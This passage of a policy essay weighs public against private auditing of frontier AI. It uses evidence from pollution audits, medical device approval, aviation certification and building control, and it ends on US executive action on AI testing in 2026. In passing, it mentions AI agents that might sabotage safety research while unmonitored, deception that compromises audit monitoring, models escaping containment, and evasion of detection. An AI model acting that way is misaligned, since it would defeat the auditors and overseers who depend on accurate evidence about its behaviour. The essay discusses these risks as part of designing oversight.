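Buying expertise is sensible as long as the regulator can still ask the right question and understand the answer. If the regulator in the example had asked only whether the monitor was working again, the expert would have truthfully answered yes, and nobody would have looked at the nine missing days. A regulator without technical staff would also struggle to notice that 300 clean tests don't rule out a 1 percent failure rate. Commissioned reviews can reduce the number of specialists a government needs, but it still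 needs a core team of its own. The regulator should also keep the test methods and data, or the consultancy will learn more from each review than the government does.

Reviews may also come too late to prevent damage. Financial regulators are allowed to use them to prevent harm, and an AI regulator could order one before a risky system went into use, but somebody has to see a warning sign first. The process also takes time. The ICO must generally give at least 28 days to comply with an assessment notice, though it can demand compliance in under seven days where it reasonably suspects a breach and considers the speed necessary. An AI regulator would need a similar emergency route, and probably a few experts already under contract.

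### Which AI companies could already face a review?

The existing British powers cover parts of the AI industry. Ofcom oversees chatbots that count as regulated online services, and the Information Commission oversees any developer whose handling of personal data falls under British law. If the unmonitored agents in the example had access to customers' conversations, the Commission could order a report on whether the company had kept those conversations secure, but not on whether the agents might sabotage safety research, because that isn't a data protection question.

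Financial regulation offers another way to commission reviews of AI companies. The PRA's *Reports by skilled persons* (2024) extends reviews to "critical third parties", outside suppliers on which the financial system depends. If enough banks relied on one company's models, the Treasury could in principle designate that company a critical third party, and the financial regulators could then have an expert review it. The review would have to concern the services the company provides to the financial sector.

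For frontier developers, the EU's Article 92 experts and the FRONTIER Act's repeat assessments are similar to this model but not identical. Unlike a repeat assessment, a review modelled on section 166 would let the regulator ask a question that no earlier auditor had considered, such as what the agents did while they were unmonitored.

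## The case for keeping audits mainly in private hands

In a commissioned review, the regulator sets the question and a private expert does the work. Many people who work on AI auditing would give the state a smaller role and let private auditors plan audits as well as carry them out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the 48 authors work for groups that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the outcome. Not every author endorses every claim.

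### Private auditors under public rules

Frontier systems change quickly, and few people have the skills to audit them. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough of these people, and to adapt when a new kind of model appears.

Auditors also need long-term access to secret material, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer's public chatbot may have good safeguards while a more capable model that only its staff use has weak ones, or the developer may relax a filter the week after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and keep monitoring it. Businesses already share secrets with private outsiders on strict terms. In a merger, for instance, a "clean team" can read confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

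Another argument for private audits is that they divide power over AI. Governments will write the rules for AI, enforce them and run national security policy. If they also did most of the auditing, a single institution would control nearly all oversight. Private auditors have different incentives from governments and make different mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues think a purely private market could turn into "compliance theater", so they want the state to set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, supervise auditors, and penalize negligent or misleading audits. They recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards.

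### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit can't support the same conclusions as a three-year one, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. The levels range from the auditor largely taking the company's word to the auditor assuming that the company may be trying to deceive.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Who audits |
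|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations |
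| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that can inspect their work |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement |

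They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

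The state's role grows with the assurance level. From AAL-3 up, the oversight body reads unredacted reports, and someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. At AAL-4, auditors may need security clearances, and the government probably has to take part to provide legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 audits for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

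Despite the labels "public" and "private", this brings them closer to Stein and colleagues, who would also leave routine audits to private firms and bring the state into the most sensitive white-box tests. Much of the disagreement is about which level today's models require. Someone who believes a current model could help build a biological weapon will want AAL-3 now, and with it a larger role for the state.

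### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A draft federal bill from Anthropic would leave much less to the state. The company had shared it with a few congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers, which could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger listed in the bill, such as a biological weapon, would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

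*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that evaluators under the bill would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

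Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government never uses the power.

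In June the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Licences for evaluators could raise similar concerns, because an official who can withdraw a licence can press its holder to fail a company that the official dislikes.

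Critics replied that the bill would produce poor audits. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. This is a serious flaw because the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in court with evidence from someone the developer had chosen. The need for protection from arbitrary officials is a good reason to involve a court, but doing so doesn't make up for missing evidence.

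Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

The draft also asks for less than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in June, when he wanted AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and auditing, and no release for models that fall short. American aviation is one of the industries where public bodies take part in every step of an audit. Cimino said the draft left out some of what the company wants, and promised clearer wording on the role of US states in setting standards for evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies. His ideas met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei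 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### Would a market attract better examiners?

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the FRONTIER Act's licensed market would attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from the AI institutes. He draws on a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their proposal, the government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

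King expects reputation to keep auditors good at their work, since no developer wants one who is slow, incompetent or expensive. He may be right that a market would attract capable people. But Bullock expects the same preference for fast, cheap auditors to ruin the audits. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent that, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep auditors competing without requiring them to hold a licence.

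Supporters of public audit also fear that a government that buys all its expertise will lose the ability to judge it. King partly agrees. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI to develop shared test methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, five times what the House science committee approved that month.

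### Speed, once access and clearance count

A private auditor can probably write a new test or hire an engineer faster than a ministry can. But an audit can't start until the auditor has access. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators typically work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing. The auditor may also need a secure place to work. Anyone who handles classified weapons data needs a clearance, which only the government can grant, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some of the material.

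Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and plans to release it in May. A private team that starts negotiating in March might get two weeks of testing. Government inspectors with a standing legal right of access could start testing the same day, and some might already have clearances. UK AISI has no such right, but it tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it.

Private auditors are likely to be faster at tests that need no confidential information, such as checking whether a model can solve hacking challenges. For deeper audits, speed depends more on who already has access, and a legislature can grant standing access to a private auditor as easily as to a public one. Neither kind of auditor could finish a months-long AAL-2 audit before every release. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5.1 in September. To address this, Brundage and colleagues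 propose automated monitoring and findings that expire when the system changes.

### Three auditors with two clients each

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company. AI auditors could depend even more on each client. Suppose six developers each buy a $1 million audit every year, and three auditors serve two developers each. Losing one client would halve an auditor's income, from $2 million to $1 million. The loss would still be half if each audit cost $5 million.

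Brundage and colleagues respond by requiring auditors to diversify their revenue from AAL-2 and by banning payment from the developer from AAL-3, which means someone else has to pay. If a public body collects a levy and hands out the work, the state regains much of the power that private auditing was supposed to disperse. Insurers could pay instead, and they would lose money if an audit missed something. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has little reason to fund a search for disasters that would cost a hundred times more. Some insurers already refuse to cover any harm from AI.

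People who want public auditors can propose dispersing power within the state instead. One agency could examine developers, another could decide on penalties, and a state audit office could check both. This helps less if one president can dismiss the heads of both agencies. A president who wanted to change a private auditor's finding would have to pressure people no official can fire. A private market therefore gives some protection against an overbearing government, but much less against the developers that fund it.

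### Would developers tell a contractor more?

A contract can limit what a private auditor does with a developer's secrets, whereas an agency might use those secrets to impose a fine. Security testing is an encouraging precedent. Companies hire outsiders to break into their systems, and the two sides then fix the weaknesses together.

Anthropic's conduct in September 2026 fits this argument. It granted outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei describes that access as similar to an employee's. In the same month, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, but fear of a fine can't explain that, because UK AISI can't impose fines. Anthropic also made the commitment to evaluators voluntarily, and no law stops it from withdrawing the access.

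Earlier practice supports the case for public bodies instead. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. Their examples of deeper access, to models' written reasoning and to internal documents, came from work with government institutes. Developers seem willing to give deeper access to some outsiders who can't punish them, whether public or private.

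Private auditors would lose part of this advantage once the law required them to report what they find. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and the FRONTIER Act would send the IVO's whole report to the government. A developer that feared the agency would then have reason to be careful with the contractor too. An auditor who promised total secrecy might learn more, but wouldn't be able to warn anyone about what they found.

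Supporters of public audit would rather rely on legal powers, like those of bank examiners and the European Commission, than on developers' candour. Brundage and colleagues propose a weaker substitute, in which an auditor who is refused access without good reason assumes the worst and reports accordingly. That works only if a developer with a bad report loses customers, insurance or permission to operate.

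### Agreement and disagreement over an oversight board

Brundage and colleagues largely agree with supporters of an oversight board. Both want private auditors to do most of the examining, with access to secrets and with methods that can change without a new law, and both want someone to have the power to remove a bad auditor. Anthropic's draft also favors private examiners but has no comparable system for controlling their quality.

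| Question | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does an auditor qualify? | Accreditation | A licence, for auditors of the largest developers | Registration and self-certification |
| Who sets standards for auditors? | A non-profit, with final government approval | The Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody in the federal government |
| Who pays? | Someone other than the developer from AAL-3 | The developer | The developer may |
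| Who can block a model? | Outside the proposal | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

Brundage and colleagues would make the overseer somewhat independent of ministers, while the FRONTIER Act would place it inside a government department. They would also do more than the Act to reduce auditors' financial dependence on developers, at least for the most demanding audits.

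The disagreement with Anthropic's draft is about which failure to guard against first. A licensing office might approve poor methods or favour its friends. Without one, developers might hire the least demanding evaluator. The second seems more likely, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to seek a lenient evaluator no matter who is in government.

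## Do public examiners do better than private ones?

Researchers have tested whether auditors are lenient towards the companies that choose and pay them, and the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has made its dirtier factories hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

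The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and properly auditing a typical textile factory cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

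### When the factory no longer picks the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system, chosen at random, and made four changes for the rest:

- A random draw decided which private auditor each plant had to use.
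- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

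Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just within the legal limit for airborne particles, meaning 75 to 100 percent of it. The colleges' measurements put only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29 percent of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty.

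Better auditors joining the new system can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen it.

About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Many plants were so far over the limit that they could cut pollution a lot and still break the law. One common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty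 plants in the comparison group, and with less weight on their readings, the fall is 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the audits. The evidence for a separate effect is strongest for the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. That comparison wasn't randomised, though, and auditors had already reported more pollution under the new system before the bonus existed, so assignment, fixed pay and re-measurement must have had some effect without it. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits mattered, since auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at plants under the old system, though not at plants under the new one.

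Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and as long as the factory chooses its auditor, one with a reputation for leniency still wins work, whatever the fee.

The trial shows that private auditors can become much more honest when somebody other than the client assigns, pays and checks them. It can't show that public examiners do better than private ones, because no government inspector took part in the audits. The regulator was unusually committed. It approved the changes and had people on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. A reluctant regulator might get less out of the same reform.

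### When the government doubles its inspections

The same researchers also tested the regulator's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the extra visits to be random. The extra inspections hardly changed emissions and improved compliance only slightly.

The likely reason is that random visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. These visits found more extreme polluters than the random ones did. Duflo and colleagues used a model of these choices to estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

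Taking such choices away from inspectors, as people who worry about corruption often want to do, would have wasted most of the extra effort here. But the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. More honest private audits could supply some of that information, so it makes more sense to see the public and private examiners in the two trials as parts of one system than as rivals.

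### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical devices seem to allow a more direct comparison. In the European Union, a "notified body", a private organisation authorised by a government, certifies a manufacturer's product. In the United States, a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether a device can be sold.

For years almost nobody could compare the results of public and private examiners. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, describes researchers who asked manufacturers about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in the UK, including which body had approved each one. Only four manufacturers supplied the data. The notified bodies weren't much more forthcoming. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which someone writing on behalf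 of one notified body refused to share clinical data and described the body as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer".

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, compiled records on 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of the 77 that the United States approved first. After adjustment for device type, company size and other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the devices that Europe approved first (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

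All 309 devices had a notified body's certificate. The study therefore compares devices that had already satisfied the FDA with devices that hadn't, including 103 that the United States had not approved at all. That is some evidence that FDA reviewers caught dangers the European reviewers missed.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because manufacturers decide where to launch and may take their riskier designs to Europe first. Recalls are also an awkward measure of a reviewer, because they partly reflect how risky the devices were to begin with. In American data on about 28,500 devices, those that went through the FDA's full approval process had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those that took an easier route, but the devices that need full approval, such as pacemakers, are inherently riskier.

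The standards for high-risk devices also differed in this period. Notified bodies certified safety, whereas the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, often from a large randomised trial. The timing of approvals suggests that this difference mattered more than who the reviewer was. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that the median gap between the two approvals was one month for devices that the FDA cleared as similar to an existing product, but 36 months for new devices that needed full approval. If government reviewers were simply slow, the gap for the first group should have been long too.

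Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, likewise found a lag of three to seven years for new heart devices. Only 7 of the 27 European-certified devices they examined also had FDA approval.

### What the longer trials bought

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013 to work out whether the American delay was worth it for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open.

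| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Private notified bodies | The FDA |
| What the maker must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Average number of stents a doctor could choose from | 39 | 11 |
| Share with a published clinical trial | 20% of stents sold only in the EU | 85% of FDA-approved stents |
| Average number of patients in those trials | 280 | 1,313 |

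European doctors got stents 10 months earlier on average than American doctors, and some of those stents never reached the United States. But European doctors often had little idea how well the stents worked. Grennan and Town compared stents on sale in Europe that were going through American trials with stents that weren't. Doctors' use of the stents in trials grew and became steadier as the trials went on, which suggests that they were learning from the results. Their use of the other stents neither grew nor became steadier, even though they were implanting them throughout.

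In their model, Europe would have done best with trials at least 16 or 17 months longer than it required. Patients and manufacturers together would have gained up to 3 to 7 percent. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best available. Europe also learned from the results of the stricter American trials, so Europeans would have lost 6.4 percent if the FDA had cut its testing to the European level.

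These estimates cover one product and depend on the model. Because both the US and Europe required proof of safety, the study can't show what a stricter or looser safety standard would do. It also doesn't really test the reviewers, because they applied different legal standards. A notified body could have insisted on the same trials if European law had required them, and the FDA would have approved stents faster if Congress had required only proof of safety.

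### Breast implants filled with the wrong silicone

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how a private reviewer can fail even when the standard is clear. PIP told its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but it filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries received PIP implants before France stopped their sale in 2010, and a French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

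TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It didn't inspect the company's business records, which could have revealed purchases of the wrong gel, or have any implants examined. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect business records or examine devices, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem.

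Public regulators were also partly at fault. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent a warning letter about how the company made its saline implants. PIP kept selling implants in Europe for another decade, and French inspectors uncovered the fraud only after reports of ruptures had mounted.

European law now requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. The EU kept private reviewers but changed their duties, much as the Gujarat experiment did with its surprise measurements.

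### Private reviewers using the FDA's own standard

The closest direct comparison comes from the FDA. Under a third-party review programme that Congress created in 1997, manufacturers of certain low- and moderate-risk medical devices can choose an accredited private organisation instead of the FDA for the first review. Both kinds of reviewer assess whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA then makes the final decision.

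The programme was meant to free FDA staff for harder cases, but staff often had to redo the private reviews. The agency's 2018 plan aimed for 85 percent of third-party reviews to need no repeat by 2021, according to FDAnews' *FDA to Rely More on 510(k) Reviews Conducted by Third Parties* (2018). Instead, repeats became more common in 2021 and 2022. The private reviewers' share of applications had already fallen from 9.3 percent in 2008 to 2.4 percent in 2020. In 2021 the FDA withdrew one organisation's accreditation for misrepresenting who did its final reviews, leaving nine accredited organisations.

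This evidence against private review has a weakness, because the FDA's own staff decide whether a private review is good enough, and they may be quick to distrust work they would have done differently. Reviewers who see few applications also get little practice. A fairer test would send the same applications to FDA and private reviewers, hide who wrote each review, and check which devices later caused harm. The FDA and the industry haven't given up on the programme. FDA minutes show that, in negotiations over the next device-fee agreement, they agreed to move ahead with proposals for third-party review.

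The FDA's reviews have uneven results. MedTech Dive reported on a study of 230 high-risk devices the agency approved between 2005 and 2015. Of the devices that got some form of expedited review, 62 percent were later recalled, compared with 30 percent of those that went through the standard process. Expedited devices are often newer in design, which may explain part of the gap. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because priority review took longer on average.

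More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade have had serious recalls, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). The researchers found no consistent features that would have let a reviewer identify these devices beforehand. The GAO has kept the FDA's oversight of medical products on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2009, partly because of staffing problems.

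### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates more than the FDA does. It lets a unit of Boeing's own employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees and controls their careers, so their work is less like an outside audit than a notified body's is.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development and didn't give the FAA important details about it. The agency, which had handed much of the safety assessment to Boeing's unit, didn't fully understand the system until after the first of two crashes. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

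An 18-month investigation by a House of Representatives committee found that some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA hadn't passed on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. After the first crash, the FAA itself estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Delegation left the agency badly informed before the first crash, but it can't explain the decision to keep the MAX flying afterward.

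In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the members of a manufacturer's unit, managers may not interfere with them, and the agency can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The FAA had also taken back the narrower task of issuing airworthiness certificates, for every new MAX from November 2019 and for Boeing's 787 from 2022. This certificate is the final approval of one finished aircraft, whereas the failure with MCAS was in the approval of the design. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate only a few months earlier, but an inspector can't easily see bolts behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft.

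In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the production line. That may well be a better use of their time, since someone watching the line could have noticed the missing bolts.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

A market with many private inspectors makes it easier for those being inspected to find a lenient one. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

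The researchers didn't assign competitors at random, and garages in busy areas may see somewhat different cars. But the second result is what we would expect if garages competed by being lenient. The state restricted prices, so garages couldn't undercut each other by much, and an easy pass was one of the few other ways to attract drivers. If the law fixes AI evaluators' fees but developers still choose among them, the evaluators may also compete on leniency instead of price.

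In England, government inspectors also had to compete for work. From the 1980s, a developer could have its building plans checked by either the local council or a private "approved inspector". In 2017, flammable cladding spread a fire at Grenfell Tower in London that killed 72 people. The local council's building control department had approved the recent refurbishment that added the cladding.

The public inquiry into the fire reported in 2024 that the department had failed in its legal duty to check that the refurbishment met the regulations. It also criticised the market, in which private inspectors had a commercial interest in keeping customers and competition had given councils a similar conflict. Public inspectors aren't independent if their department needs the client's business. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should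 do building control.

By then Parliament had removed developers' choice of inspector for the tallest residential buildings, which a new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has checked since October 2023. In 2025, decisions that the regulator was supposed to make within 12 weeks often took more than six months, which held up new homes and safety repairs. Some of the delay came from poor applications, but the regulator was also short of skilled staff. No study has yet shown whether the buildings it approves are safer.

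### Public employment explains less than who controls the audit

None of these cases compares public and private examiners doing the same job to the same standard and measures the resulting harm. The FDA's third-party programme comes closest, but its data cover repeated work, not injuries. So there is no good basis for saying that examiners do better simply because the government employs them. The ratings given by American bank examiners support this conclusion, since they differed depending on which government the examiners worked for.

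Stein and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that how well auditing works depends mainly on independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A public body has an advantage in independence because it doesn't need the client's money, unless it competes for clients as English councils did. The law can give private auditors access to evidence too. The Grenfell inspectors and the FAA had legal powers that most private auditors lack.

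Two practices have better support than public employment alone. The first is to stop the examined company from choosing and paying its examiner. Evidence from New York's garages and England's building inspectors shows why. The second is to check the examiner's work independently. The Gujarat trial included both changes in a package that worked, and PCAOB inspections improved private audits even though companies still picked their auditors. Surprise visits seem especially useful where a company might cheat, as PIP did.

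Honest reports still have to lead to action. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator was willing to punish them, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA made an honest forecast but let the 737 MAX keep flying.

### Carrying the results over to AI

Gujarat's regulator could check an auditor cheaply because two competent chemists who measure the same chimney should get similar results. AI tests are noisier. Suppose a model can take over a simulated network in 30 percent of attempts, and an auditor sees 3 successes in 10 attempts. A second team that runs another 10 has about a 30 percent chance of seeing at most one success or at least five, so a bonus for matching the second team would reward luck. With 100 attempts each, the teams' success rates would usually be much closer, but long hacking tests are expensive. Two honest teams may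 also get different results because one writes better prompts.

The Gujarat formula reduced noise by averaging readings for several pollutants. An AI auditor with two clients would have far fewer results to average. At first, a checker might do better to verify things that shouldn't vary, such as whether the auditor ran every test it reported and whether the logs match the published scores.

Random assignment would also be weaker with so few firms. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. If a lottery chose among three AI auditors every year, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor again, and people in the field would all know each other. Even so, the auditor's income would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill.

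The finding about inspectors' discretion also applies to AI, though an examiner has to choose among a company's many models, safeguards and internal uses rather than among several hundred factories. A fixed checklist for every release would resemble Gujarat's random visits. An examiner who sees odd behaviour in a coding agent's logs should be free to spend the next month on that agent.

Unsettled tests cause more trouble for the last step, deciding what to do about the result. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, so an honest reading showed whether a factory was breaking the law. An honest score on a bioweapons test can't show that yet, because regulators haven't set a limit. Once they do, they should watch for models that score just below it, since readings just below the limit revealed that Gujarat's auditors were filing false reports. But researchers could see that pattern because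 they had readings from many plants, and five or six frontier models a year would be too few to reveal it.

The stent findings on delay are also hard to apply to AI. Trials lasting 16 months longer made sense for a product that doctors might use for years, but a frontier developer would have replaced its model well before such a trial ended. Grennan and Town found that closer monitoring after approval could replace some of the trials beforehand. If doctors learned as much from monitoring as from the trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18 percent. Monitoring could similarly replace some testing before release for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can change or withdraw. It would be a poor substitute for testing an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

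AI could provide the direct comparison that the older industries lack. A government could give its AI institute and a private auditor the same access to the same model for the same three weeks, and not let either see the other's findings until both had reported. A third team could then investigate any disagreements. With so few developers, it would take years to collect many such comparisons, but even one would show whether either examiner had missed something the other found.

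## Can government auditors be kept free of political control?

A government institute could outperform every private auditor in such a trial and still be of little use if a minister could tell it which developers to fail. Politicians might misuse an AI auditor in four ways. They could have it favour some companies and punish others, have it test a model's political opinions as well as its dangers, keep embarrassing findings secret, or give the top jobs to loyalists who would do all this without being asked. Events in the United States in 2026 bear on all four, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

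### A voluntary test and a forced withdrawal

When the Trump administration took up AI testing, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a left-leaning legal institute.

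President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), explains that advanced AI strengthens the country but brings "new national security considerations". The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

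The security case is serious. Claude Mythos Preview had shown in the spring that a model could take over a simulated company network, and a month's head start could let banks and hospitals fix their software before attackers get a similar tool. Secrecy also has a purpose, because a developer that knows the benchmark can train for it, and a hostile state could use it to learn what American testers would miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that early review may catch routes to abuse sooner, but warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

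Political influence at this stage seems to have weakened the test. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, an investor who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to hold back the order and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone.

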